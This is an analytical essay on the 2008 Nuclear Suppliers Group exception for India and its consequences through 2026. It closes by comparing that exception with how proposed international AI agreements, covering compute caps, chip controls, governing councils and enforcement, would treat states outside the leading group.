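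Defenders could answer that governments may revise a political commitment, but 189 states had endorsed this one, and 45 of them set it aside for India without asking the rest. Opponents also cited the paragraph on exports in Resolution 1172, but it only "encourages" states to act, which is too weak to be a legal prohibition. The exception was therefore probably lawful, with some doubt over Article I, but it broke a promise the suppliers had made to the other members of the treaty.

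### What India gave for it

Supporters of the deal argued that the alternatives had failed. Srivastava calls further demands that India sign the NPT a dead end. Supporters thought it better to put India's civil plants under permanent inspection and tie the country to the exporters' rules than to continue a boycott that had not stopped its weapons program. ElBaradei also supported the deal as a practical step toward applying safeguards everywhere, and he expected it to improve safety.

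India's promise about exports mostly confirmed what its government already did, though it looks valuable beside what the Khan network had done. The Congressional Research Service judged that the pledges might be "little more than a formality". India's export record was good but not spotless. The United States sanctioned two Indian nuclear scientists in 2004 over dealings with Iran, and a Washington research institute reported that Indian purchasing offices had handed out sensitive centrifuge designs with their tenders.

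Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, told Congress in April 2006 that India had got "virtually all that they wanted". His testimony, published by CSIS, described the American gains as mostly speculative. India could buy uranium abroad and still expand its production of bomb material. The United States, Russia, Britain and France had all declared that they had stopped producing such material for weapons, and China was believed to have stopped. Robert Joseph, the American official in charge of arms control, said Washington still wanted India to stop but would not make that a condition of the deal. Singh told parliament that India would not accept a moratorium on production.

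A second complaint was that other countries had kept their NPT commitments partly in return for access to civil nuclear technology, and India now had that access while keeping its bombs. Perkovich (2005), in *Faulty Promises*, had recognized at the outset that Washington wanted the world to accept India as a responsible possessor of nuclear weapons outside the treaty. The practical worry was that NPT members would be less willing to accept new obligations, such as Additional Protocols or limits on enrichment, after India had refused the existing ones and still received most of the benefits.

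The United States did gain some influence over India's diplomacy while the deal was pending. At the IAEA, India voted in September 2005 to find Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and in February 2006 to report it to the Security Council. Shortly before the second vote, the American ambassador in New Delhi caused an uproar in India by saying publicly that Congress would not support the nuclear deal unless India voted against Iran. The episode also shows the difficulty of using a single, irreversible concession as leverage, because the United States could no longer threaten to withhold it once it had been granted.

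### Would imported uranium free Indian uranium for bombs?

The critics' best quotation came from K. Subrahmanyam, a leading Indian strategist. In December 2005 he advised India to classify as many reactors as possible as civilian, run them on foreign fuel, and conserve its own uranium "for weapon-grade plutonium production". Whether this would matter depended on how much uranium India could mine in a year.

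*Fissile Materials in South Asia* (Mian, Nayyar and colleagues, 2006) estimated that India needed about 475 tonnes of domestic uranium a year, with about 430 tonnes going to its power reactors, 35 to its two plutonium-producing research reactors and 10 to its enrichment plants. Its mines produced less than 300 tonnes. India was making up the difference from an old stockpile that the study projected would run out by 2007. A new mining area in Andhra Pradesh could raise production to between 450 and 500 tonnes if the government overcame local opposition.

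The study's fuel rates can be applied to all the reactors that India expected to have running by 2008, leaving out CIRUS and the reactors that already used foreign fuel. The result, in tonnes a year, is roughly this:

| | Without imports | With imports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight power reactors outside safeguards | 340 | 340 |
| Eight newly safeguarded reactors, plus Rajasthan 1 and 2 | 300 | 0 |
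| Dhruva and the enrichment plants | 35 | 35 |
| Domestic uranium needed | 675 | 375 |
| Mine production with the new area | 450 to 500 | 450 to 500 |
| Balance | 175 to 225 short | 75 to 125 spare |

At the old mining rate of 300 tonnes, India would have been short of uranium even with imports. With both imports and new mines, it would have had a surplus, which it could use to make weapons-grade plutonium in an uninspected power reactor. Such a reactor normally gets about 7,000 megawatt-days of heat from each tonne of fuel. To do this, the operators would remove the fuel after about 1,000, so producing the same heat would take seven tonnes instead of one. At the 0.9 kilograms per tonne that Rajaraman gives for India's research reactors, those seven tonnes would contain about 6.3 kilograms of plutonium, or about one kilogram for each of the six extra tonnes of uranium.

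A surplus of 75 to 125 tonnes would therefore yield roughly 80 to 130 kilograms a year. In the summary of an earlier draft, *Fissile material in South Asia and implications of US-India nuclear deal* (2006), Mian and colleagues put the extra output at 60 to 100 kilograms. At five kilograms per warhead, that is enough for 12 to 20 more warheads a year, at a time when India was making enough for about seven.

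The same summary warned that under the deal India could make enough plutonium for 40 to 50 warheads a year. More than half would come from the new breeder at Kalpakkam, which would produce an estimated 130 to 140 kilograms annually. Rajaraman, one of the summary's four authors, argued in 2008 that the breeder's output had little to do with imports, because the section that makes weapons-grade plutonium uses depleted uranium, of which India had plenty. With the breeder and Dhruva, production would rise from about 32 to 167 kilograms a year whether or not anyone sold India fuel. The United States could have prevented this only by getting the breeder onto the civil list. Rajaraman also doubted that India would run its power reactors for plutonium, because their refueling machines could not work fast enough and the breeder would already supply more than a minimal deterrent needed.

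*Atoms for War?* (Tellis 2006) rejected the substitution argument altogether. India had uranium reserves of 78,000 tonnes. It would need at most 35,690 tonnes to run all its reactors for the rest of their lives, even if the eight power reactors closed to inspectors each devoted a quarter of the core to weapons plutonium. That plutonium would be enough for over 2,000 additional weapons. Tellis attributed the uranium shortage to temporary limits on mining and milling, and noted that India was separating less weapons plutonium than it could.

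Daryl Kimball replied, in an article reposted by Countercurrents, that nobody doubted the reserves, but India was extracting only about 300 tonnes of uranium a year, almost two-thirds of what it needed. Tellis was right about what India could do over several decades, but Kimball was right about the years just ahead, when India would have had to choose between electricity and a larger arsenal. Imports made that choice much easier. The existing rate of weapons production was never at risk, because the two research reactors used so little uranium.

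The claim that imports would free uranium for weapons is correct, but the amount was smaller than in the most alarming figures. Neither side could show what India intended. Its government said it wanted a "credible minimum deterrent" but declined to say how large that was.

### Why the decision named India

Any state outside the NPT could in principle have taken the seven steps in the decision, and the group could have offered trade to every state that did. China reportedly favored general criteria, which might have made its partner Pakistan eligible. Mian and colleagues record that Pakistan asked Washington for the same deal and that Washington refused.

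American officials cited the two countries' records to justify treating India and Pakistan differently. A 2006 commentary from Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, argued that India had not shared its nuclear technology with other countries and that Pakistan did not merit similar treatment, as Bush had made clear on a visit to Islamabad. Few governments disagreed, since the Khan network had been exposed only two years before.

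It would have been hard to turn that judgment into a rule. Pakistan had also stopped testing in 1998, and both of its power reactors were already under safeguards, whereas India was keeping eight outside. Criteria based on current behavior might have admitted Pakistan within a few years of tightening its export controls. Criteria that counted past exports would have excluded it permanently. Stricter tests that many NPT members would have respected, such as ratifying the test ban or ending production of bomb material, would have excluded India. It is difficult to write a general rule that would have admitted India in 2008 and kept Pakistan out permanently without making the past decisive, as the NPT's drafters had done.

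The Bush administration also had little reason to look for general criteria. It wanted a partnership with India, and the NSG would have had to agree on every criterion by consensus. Reluctant governments could accept a single exception more easily because it did not extend to any other state. *Completing the U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Agreement* (Tellis 2023) describes the trade as a privilege no other state outside the treaty had received.

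The decision therefore gave India much of what a graduation path would have offered, but did not create one. Even if Pakistan and Israel had made the same seven commitments as India, the suppliers would have had no obligation to give them anything in return.

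## What followed the exception, 2008 to 2026

In 2008, supporters of the India exception expected India to buy many foreign reactors and move closer to the rules that bind NPT members. Critics expected India to build bombs faster, Pakistan to follow, and NPT members to lose faith in the treaty. After 18 years, both forecasts look poor. India bought a lot of uranium but few reactors, its arsenal grew at about the old pace, and the NPT's problems mostly had other causes.

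### What India did with its promises

India has kept most of the commitments listed in the 2008 decision. Its safeguards agreement entered into force on 11 May 2009, and by the end of 2014 all 14 power reactors in the separation plan were under inspection. Its Additional Protocol took effect in July 2014, five years after the IAEA's board approved it. India has not tested a nuclear device since 1998, and no evidence has emerged that it sold enrichment or reprocessing technology.

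In October 2008 President Bush certified to Congress that India had adhered to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export guidelines in the proper way. A commentary from the Indian institute IDSA, reposted by India Writes, calls that certification false. The group recognizes a state as an adherent only if the state asks the IAEA to publish its letter, and India did not ask until 9 May 2016. The objection is procedural, and the commentary does not suggest that India ignored the guidelines in the meantime.

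India's promise to work toward a treaty on bomb material has not constrained it, because negotiations never began. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), by IPFM, an international panel of experts on such material, lists India as still producing plutonium for weapons and highly enriched uranium for submarine reactors.

IAEA safeguards also cover only 0.4 tonnes of the about 11 tonnes of plutonium India has separated. India decided to keep all its reprocessing plants closed to the IAEA, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026) in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the SIPRI yearbook.

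### Plenty of uranium, few reactors

The fuel arrived quickly. France's AREVA agreed in December 2008 to sell 300 tonnes of uranium, and Russia, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Canada later signed larger contracts. India's power reactors had run at about half their capacity in 2008 because they were short of fuel, but four years later they were running at nearly 80 percent.

Australia took much longer. Its Labor Party refused to sell uranium to any country outside the NPT until 2011, and Australia and India signed an agreement in 2014. On 9 July 2026 Prime Ministers Narendra Modi and Anthony Albanese announced in Melbourne that they had settled the last administrative arrangement, so sales could begin. Dutta (2026), in *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*, puts Australia's share of the world's uranium at about 28 percent. The deal gives India another supplier, but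 India had managed without Australian uranium for the 18 years since the exception.

Foreign reactor sales to India have mostly fallen short of expectations. Before Congress voted in 2008, India's foreign secretary wrote that his government intended to reserve at least two sites for American reactors with a capacity of at least 10,000 megawatts. American companies have built none, and construction has not begun on the six reactors France planned for the west coast. Only Russia has gone ahead with new reactors. It was already building two at Kudankulam before 2008 and has four more under construction there.

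The main obstacle was an Indian law of August 2010 that made suppliers as well as operators liable for damage from an accident. In most countries only the operator is liable, and foreign companies did not want the extra risk. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials raised the problem with India repeatedly up to 2012, without much success. High construction costs and local protests also slowed the projects, so a different law might not have produced many more reactors.

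In December 2025 India's parliament changed course and passed the SHANTI Act, which lets private companies build and run nuclear power stations, previously a state monopoly. The act also sharply limits an operator's right to recover damages from its suppliers, so foreign companies can sell reactors or work with Indian partners at much less risk. The government keeps control of enrichment and reprocessing. It wants 100,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047. India had about 8,800 in 2025, roughly twice as much as in 2008, and Indian engineers had built most of the added capacity.

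### Two arsenals grow side by side

SIPRI's estimates for early 2008 are a baseline for testing the critics' main prediction. The table lists them alongside Kristensen and Korda's figures for 2026 and recent estimates of weapons material. The material figures for India come from IPFM's *Countries*, and those for Pakistan come from the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor.

| | India | Pakistan |
| --- | --- | --- |
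| Warheads, January 2008 | 60 to 70 | About 60 |
| Warheads, January 2026 | About 190 | About 170 |
| Plutonium available for weapons | 0.7 tonnes | 0.54 tonnes |
| Highly enriched uranium | 5.7 tonnes, mainly for submarines | 5 tonnes, all available for weapons |
| Reactor-grade plutonium outside safeguards | 9.9 tonnes | None listed |
| Reactors making weapons plutonium | 1 | 4 |

India added about 125 warheads in 18 years, or seven a year, which is about the rate it could already manage in 2006. Mian and colleagues had warned that under the deal it could make enough plutonium for 40 to 50 a year, but its arsenal has not grown at anything near that rate.

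Most of the predicted increase was to come from the breeder reactor at Kalpakkam. Its builders planned to start it in 2010, but India did not announce that it was loading the first fuel until March 2024. The rest depended on India using power reactors to make weapons-grade plutonium. Rajaraman, who doubted in 2008 that India would do this, seems to have been right, since IPFM attributes all of India's weapons-grade plutonium to its two research reactors, CIRUS and Dhruva.

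That conclusion depends on the accuracy of the estimates. No inspector enters the eight closed power reactors, so analysts estimate the plutonium stock from the reactors they believe India uses for weapons. They could miss a secret production run in one of the others. The estimates are also not fully consistent. At five kilograms a warhead, 0.7 tonnes of plutonium is enough for 140 warheads, so an estimate of 190 warheads implies smaller cores or a stock above the central estimate.

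India could also expand its arsenal faster. It has a large stock of reactor-grade plutonium and a breeder reactor that can use it as fuel, and it reportedly plans another reactor the size of Dhruva. Kristensen and Korda think it may have begun to deploy a few warheads on a submarine. In March 2024 it tested a missile that can carry several warheads, and much of its recent investment has gone into longer-range weapons that seem aimed at China.

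Critics also blamed the exception for Pakistan's buildup. The Arms Control Association's *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation* (December 2016) says that Pakistan reacted by producing bomb material faster and deploying short-range nuclear weapons. The timing only partly supports this, because Pakistan was already building its second and third plutonium reactors before 2008 and started only the fourth afterwards. It presented its short-range missile as an answer to Indian plans for a rapid conventional invasion. The exception may have strengthened the case for all these weapons within Pakistan's government, but Pakistan had enough other reasons to build them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* estimates that the arsenal could reach about 200 warheads by the late 2020s, depending partly on what India does.

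### Pakistan blocks a treaty on bomb material

For decades, governments have wanted a treaty banning the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the successor of the committee that drafted the NPT, is responsible for negotiating it. The Conference has 65 members and needs consensus even to adopt a program of work. In May 2009 it agreed on a program that included these talks. Pakistan joined that consensus, then used procedural objections to stop the talks from starting, and it has blocked them ever since. When the General Assembly called for the treaty in December 2012, Pakistan cast the only vote against.

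Pakistan argues that a ban on future production would leave India permanently ahead, because India already has more material. Its diplomats say the exception made this worse by letting India save its own uranium for weapons. They want a treaty that also reduces existing stocks.

The argument is stronger on stocks than on uranium. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so India's reactor-grade stock would make more than 1,200, although this kind of plutonium is harder to use. A ban that did not cover this stock would leave India with a reserve that Pakistan cannot match. The stock came from reactors India had built and fueled itself, not from the exception.

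The treaty's failure had causes besides the exception. The conference had produced nothing since the test-ban talks of 1996, mostly because of disputes among the larger powers. Pakistan's refusal has also been convenient for India, which can support the treaty without stopping production.

### China sells reactors to Pakistan

China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. It had already built one power reactor at Chashma, in Punjab, and had a contract for a second. The guidelines' exemption for existing contracts covered the second reactor. China then agreed to build more:

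- Chashma 3 and 4, of about 340 megawatts each, began supplying power in 2016 and 2017.
- Karachi 2 and 3, of about 1,100 megawatts each, followed in 2021 and 2022.
- Work on Chashma 5, about as large as the Karachi reactors, started at the end of 2024.

All of the reactors are under IAEA safeguards, but Pakistan does not have the full-scope safeguards that the Nuclear Suppliers Group requires, and it has no exception from that condition. China says that an agreement it made with Pakistan before 2004 also covers the later reactors. American officials disagreed in 2010, saying that China had not mentioned any such reactors when it joined the group. *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in May 2010, stated that China's own export regulations made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply.

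China's claim to the exemption for existing contracts is weak for Chashma 3 and 4. It is weaker for Karachi, where the reactors are larger and of a newer design, and the contract was signed about nine years after China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. If a general promise of cooperation counts as an existing contract, the exemption has no limit. But the group cannot rule against a member without that member's consent, and the governments that had just made an exception for India had little standing to object.

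By the end of 2025, Pakistan had four working reactors from foreign contracts signed after 2008, and India had none. Although the exception allowed India to buy foreign reactors, Pakistan had a seller willing to finance and build them.

### A rule India could not vote on

In June 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group met at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, and tightened its rules on enrichment and reprocessing technology. Sellers had previously been expected to exercise restraint, and the new rules listed conditions for the buyer, including NPT membership and full-scope safeguards.

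India protested that the group was taking back part of what it had granted in 2008, and in a sense it was. The 2008 decision had left these sales under the group's ordinary rules, which did not then exclude India. The suppliers changed what India could buy by rewriting those rules, without reopening the decision. The result was close to the ban on these sales that some governments had failed to get in 2008.

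The United States, France and Russia assured India that the exception still stood, and India lost little in practice because no supplier was planning to sell it such a plant. But India had promised to follow the group's guidelines, and as a non-member it had no veto over changes to them.

### India applies, and so does Pakistan

President Obama endorsed Indian membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group in November 2010. American diplomats circulated a discussion paper on Indian membership before the Noordwijk meeting, and the group discussed its "relationship with India" every year after that but made little progress.

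Some analysts wanted the Nuclear Suppliers Group to use India's interest in joining to get more commitments from every state outside the NPT. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) published fourteen conditions that any such state should meet before joining, and argued that common terms would correct the inequality the exception had created. Indian officials did not want to reopen terms they had already won. A former foreign secretary, quoted in the IDSA commentary, called a discussion of criteria "a slippery road" and advised keeping the gains of 2008 rather than pushing hard for membership.

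India applied in May 2016, the day after asking the IAEA to publish its letter. Pakistan applied nine days later. They were the first nuclear-armed states to apply from outside the NPT.

At the group's meeting in Seoul on 23 and 24 June, most of the 48 governments were ready to admit India. A smaller number were sympathetic but wanted to agree on criteria for all outsiders before considering anyone. *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, an opinion piece in the Pakistani newspaper The News, names Switzerland and Austria among them. According to South Asian Voices, at least 12 members were believed to favor criteria. China went further, saying that an applicant had to be a party to the NPT. The South Korean chair kept the two applications off the agenda, reportedly under Chinese pressure, and members discussed the participation of non-NPT states in general.

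The group's rules probably did not require NPT membership. Their published text lists adherence to the NPT or a similar treaty as a factor for members to consider. India pointed out that France had belonged to the group for 17 years before joining the NPT. China replied that France was a founder and so had never applied. That is true, but the group admitted Argentina and Brazil, which were not founders, in the 1990s before they joined the treaty. Neither had nuclear weapons, however, so they were a weak precedent for India.

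In September China softened its position. It proposed that the group first agree on a "non-discriminatory formula" for all non-NPT states and then take up individual applications.

### Grossi's nine commitments

Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had just finished his term as the group's chair and now heads the IAEA, had the job of finding that formula. On 6 December 2016 he circulated a draft listing nine commitments that any applicant outside the NPT would make. The Arms Control Association obtained the draft and published the list.

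| What an applicant would commit to | India's position in 2016 |
| --- | --- |
| Strictly separate civil from other nuclear facilities | Done |
| Declare all civil facilities to the IAEA | Done |
| Have a safeguards agreement covering them | In force since 2009 |
| Have an Additional Protocol covering them | In force since 2014 |
| Keep imports out of uninspected plants | Already a condition of its imports |
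| Conduct no nuclear test | A voluntary moratorium only |
| Describe its plans and policies on the test-ban treaty | Not a signatory, but a statement would do |
| Support disarmament and the nonproliferation regime | A statement would do |
| Join a consensus of the other members on any later non-NPT applicant | New |

The draft is the closest governments have come to a graduation path. It named no country, and any state outside the NPT could have tried to meet its terms. But an applicant that met all nine could have gained only membership of the exporters' group, with no change of status under the treaty, and even membership would have required the unanimous agreement of the existing members.

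Critics said that Grossi had written the list around India. Most of it repeated what India had done for the 2008 exception, but the Arms Control Association slightly overstated the case when it concluded that India would have to take on nothing more. The Wire saw the commitment not to test as a difficulty for India, which had always insisted that its testing moratorium was voluntary. The last commitment would also have stopped India from being the only country to block Pakistan.

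The terms were much less useful to Pakistan, which had no Additional Protocol and no agreed separation plan. Even if it had met all nine terms and joined, it would still have needed an exception from the full-scope safeguards condition, like the one India already had, before other members could sell it a reactor.

Supporters of disarmament had a separate complaint, that the draft required too little of anyone. Every member of the group had signed the test-ban treaty, yet an applicant would only have had to describe its policy on the treaty. If a member conducted a nuclear test, the others would consult about ending trade and perhaps its membership. Japan had just secured a stronger term in its own agreement with India, where a side note provided for cooperation to stop automatically after a test. The draft also did not require anyone to stop making bomb material, a condition the IDSA commentary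 had already ruled out for India.

### Why consensus stopped it

Under the two-step plan, all 48 governments had to agree first on the criteria and then on each applicant. China or any other member could therefore block India at either stage.

China would not accept terms that admitted India and left Pakistan waiting. Few other members were ready to admit Pakistan because of the Khan network. Admitting both or neither might have satisfied China, but most members wanted India alone. Governments that cared mainly about the NPT wanted stricter terms, which India would have refused. Grossi's text, like the discussions before it, failed to satisfy all of them.

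The same rule had allowed the exception in 2008, when China gave way after a call from Bush. By 2016 China was more powerful and more invested in Pakistan. Membership also offered India more than trade did, because it would give India a permanent veto over the group's decisions, including those about the group's relations with Pakistan.

India's success elsewhere suggests that China's veto mattered more than India's conduct. Between 2016 and 2018 India joined the three other main export-control groups, which cover missile technology, conventional arms and dual-use goods, and chemical and biological materials. All three decide by consensus, and China belongs to none of them. Even there, a single member could delay entry, as Italy reportedly did in the missile group in 2015 because India was detaining two Italian marines.

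The Nuclear Suppliers Group has made little progress toward admitting India since. DIRCO's *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), issued by South Africa's foreign ministry after the group's fiftieth-anniversary meeting, does not mention India or any applicant. Slides from May 2026 still list 48 members (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). India continues to receive expressions of support, and in June 2026 India Gazette reported that Slovakia had reaffirmed a "constructive approach" to India's membership. CAPSS (2026), an Indian research institute, lists the same obstacles as ten years earlier: the consensus rule, opposition from China and some European states, and India's position outside the NPT. The Loop's *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access* says that China remains opposed, although Indian media suggested in 2022 that its opposition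 was softening.

### Has anyone else used the precedent?

No other state has obtained an exception like India's. Pakistan asked for equal treatment and did not get it. Israel had circulated its own criteria in 2007, hoping the suppliers would adopt a general rule, but they made an exception for India by name instead.

China could have cited the exception and asked the group to approve its reactor sales to Pakistan. Instead it relied on the older agreement, probably because a request would have conceded that the sales needed permission and might well have failed. So the exception has served as a precedent mainly in argument. Governments often cite it as evidence of a double standard, but none has gained a right to buy by doing so.

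### The 2026 review conference

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The first review conference after the exception, in 2010, agreed on a final document that urged members to keep their exports in line with the treaty's safeguards article. The next three conferences failed to agree on a final document.

The latest review conference ran in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and ended without an agreed text, as the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes. The eight-page final draft said in paragraph 15 that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. According to diplomats there, the American delegation insisted on criticism of Iran. Iran refused to accept it and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The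 conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and never put the text forward for a decision. He called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

Israel is the only one of the three outsiders with a clear part in any of these failures.

| Conference | What blocked agreement | Part played by the outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | A plan for a meeting on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction | Central: the zone was largely about Israel's arsenal |
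| 2022 | Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant | None |
| 2026 | Wording on Iran, and the attacks on its nuclear sites | Israel was one of the two attackers |

India's exception caused none of these review conference deadlocks. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes each to a single regional issue and thinks the conferences should stop concentrating on such issues. That would be hard with the Middle East, because Arab states still expect the other treaty members to honor the 1995 resolution, which called for a zone there free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

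Critics had also warned in 2008 that NPT members would refuse new obligations after seeing India rewarded. But the number of states with an Additional Protocol in force has risen from about 90 to more than 140. Important holdouts remain, including Brazil and Argentina, and resentment of the exception may have made them harder to persuade. Most governments, however, seem to have given little weight to India's treatment when deciding whether to accept more inspections.

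## How proposed AI agreements treat states outside the leading group

The NPT's members had to improvise terms for nuclear-armed states that the treaty did not recognize. Drafters of an AI agreement can decide in advance what should happen when a state outside the leading group catches up. Three published proposals are detailed enough to show how such a state would be treated. A US export rule of January 2025, which sorted every country into one of three groups, dealt with a similar problem.

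None of the four is in operation. As of December 2026, no treaty limits how capable an AI model a state may build, and no worldwide body inspects AI developers. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes efforts toward an agreement as at a very early stage. The United States and China agreed in 2024 to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons, but that agreement does not limit the models either country can build. The European Union's AI Act sets rules for powerful models, but only for companies that offer them in Europe.

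The most important international restrictions in force are on hardware. Since October 2022 the United States has required licenses for sales of advanced AI chips to China, and several other countries in the chip industry have added their own controls. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the requirement also covers deliveries in third countries to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

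### Why the drafts count computation and chips

A developer trains an AI model by feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. A developer can estimate the compute beforehand, so a government can set a limit on it.

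Chips are the other means of control, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized ones and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of a machine that TSMC needs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this supply chain with the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a state that wants to stay competitive has to keep buying new ones.

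Compute limits and chip denial are both imperfect. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year as methods improve. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in a little over four years, so a fixed limit would not stop a state from matching today's models. Denying chips works badly against a state that can make its own, and China already makes some.

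### One cap for every state

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. Their draft agreement is meant to stop anyone from building it, possibly for decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. The agreement therefore has to deal with states that are well behind today.

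Its main rule applies to every party in the same way:

- Training with up to 10^22 FLOP needs no permission.
- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs advance approval and must use methods on an approved list.
- Training above 10^24 FLOP is banned. For further training of models that already exist, the ban starts at 10^23.

A cluster of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Any larger cluster would have to be at a declared site open to inspectors. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because these would let developers do more under the same cap.

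The cap is below what leading developers were already using. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the cap. The United States and China would have to stop training above the cap along with everyone else, which is the largest difference from the NPT. A state that caught up with them would not gain a privileged status, because no state would have a general right to train the most powerful models.

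The draft allows exceptions for activities such as safety tests, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, which could use more than 10^24 FLOP under supervision. These exceptions are based on the activity, and none are reserved for particular states. Scher and colleagues also suggest conditions for eventually lifting the restrictions, including years of demonstrated success in making AI systems safe. Because those conditions concern the state of the science, meeting them would lift the restrictions for every country at once.

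### Who would run the agreement

The cap would be the same for every party, but at first only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council that governs the agreement. Both would have to agree to any new policy, and each could veto the technical staff's decisions. The two could also amend the agreement on their own. Other parties could recommend amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them.

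This control extends to other countries' laboratories. If a company in India or France wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in person before it started. The two governments would also receive everything the technical staff learned. A special inspection of a suspicious site would need the consent of the whole Council, so either government could apparently block an inspection of itself, a power no other party would have.

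The Council could admit new members. Scher and colleagues expect it might admit states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development", but they set no criteria for membership and leave the decision to negotiation, so a rising state would not be entitled to a seat.

A different version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same 10^24 training cap but spreads power more widely. Five of the 15 seats on its Council belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other ten go to states elected for two years with a fair geographical spread. Most decisions need a simple majority, so a permanent seat carries no veto. Exceptions to the training cap need two-thirds of the Council.

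The five reserved seats would go to the same states that the NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states. India could be elected to the Council, but it could get a reserved seat only through an amendment, which every party would have to accept. If the Council recommends a change, parties that don't object within 90 days count as accepting it, but a single objection still defeats it. This is stricter than the NPT's rule, under which an amendment can pass over the opposition of a large minority of the parties, as long as none of them holds a veto. The version run by two governments would be much easier to adapt to a new AI power, since only Washington and Beijing would have to agree, but other states would have less reason to trust it.

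Both versions contain two further inequalities, the first of which concerns chip factories. Parties can normally buy AI chips from one another, but neither version presumes that they can buy the equipment that makes the chips. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the whole Council must consent to each transfer of equipment, after weighing the risk that the buyer will divert it or leave the agreement. A party without a chip industry might never be able to build one. The reasoning behind the stricter rule is sound, because a chip wears out or becomes obsolete in a few years, while a factory can supply an entire weapons-scale program for much longer. But the rule would preserve the advantage of countries that already have factories.

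The agreement would also favor states that already have advanced models, because owners could keep running models trained before it took effect, however much compute was used to train them. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the cap by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, which reduces the unfairness. But companies keep the weights of most of the best models private, and a latecomer could not lawfully train an equivalent. The agreement's start date would work partly like the NPT's cutoff date of 1 January 1967.

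### Force against outsiders, and no easy exit

Both versions cite India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea as states that acquired nuclear weapons despite the NPT. The authors accept that the treaty probably kept the number of nuclear-armed states down, but think a similar record with AI would be a disaster. They compare a single superintelligence built by a non-signatory to "a mass thermonuclear exchange", and base the rest of their policy toward outsiders on that judgment.

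A state that stayed out would face a presumption against any sale of AI chips or chip-making equipment, and even ordinary advanced chips would need authorization. It could still rent computing power in a member state, where inspectors could see what it was doing, though under the proposal members could forbid that too. It could regain access to chips by choosing to join, which would require accepting the cap and the inspections.

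If a state pressed ahead anyway, any party could take what the draft calls Protective Actions. Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council should normally come first. After those, a party could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centers, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. Parties could use these measures against each other and against non-parties. The measures are easier to justify because, under the draft's definitions, anyone who trains above the cap without permission "shall be assumed" to be trying to build superintelligence, whatever their stated purpose.

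Using force against a state that has refused the treaty is legally doubtful, because a treaty does not normally bind non-parties. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and argue that the speed of the threat may justify acting first. The Security Council rejected a similar claim when it condemned Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in 1981. A government that expected human extinction would probably act without a better legal argument, but a government that doubted the danger would see the self-defense claim as permission for others to attack its data centers.

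Under the draft, an attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping. It may not annex territory or try to change a regime. The Council reviews each action afterwards. But in the two-member version, it would need consensus to find an action unjustified, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. In the 15-member version, a majority could make that finding.

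The withdrawal rules prevent a state from doing what North Korea did under the NPT, which was to build up a nuclear program as a member and then leave with it. A party may withdraw on the same grounds as under the NPT, but it must give 12 months' notice instead of three. During those months it must hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It can still be a target of Protective Actions after it leaves.

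These terms would be hard to enforce against the United States and China, the two states that matter most. If the United States left, it is difficult to see who would remove its chips. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are "challenging" in practice, and they mention two alternative mechanisms that the draft does not include. The United States and China could install switches that let each shut down the other's chips, or members could keep their data centers in third countries that would confiscate them if the owner withdrew.

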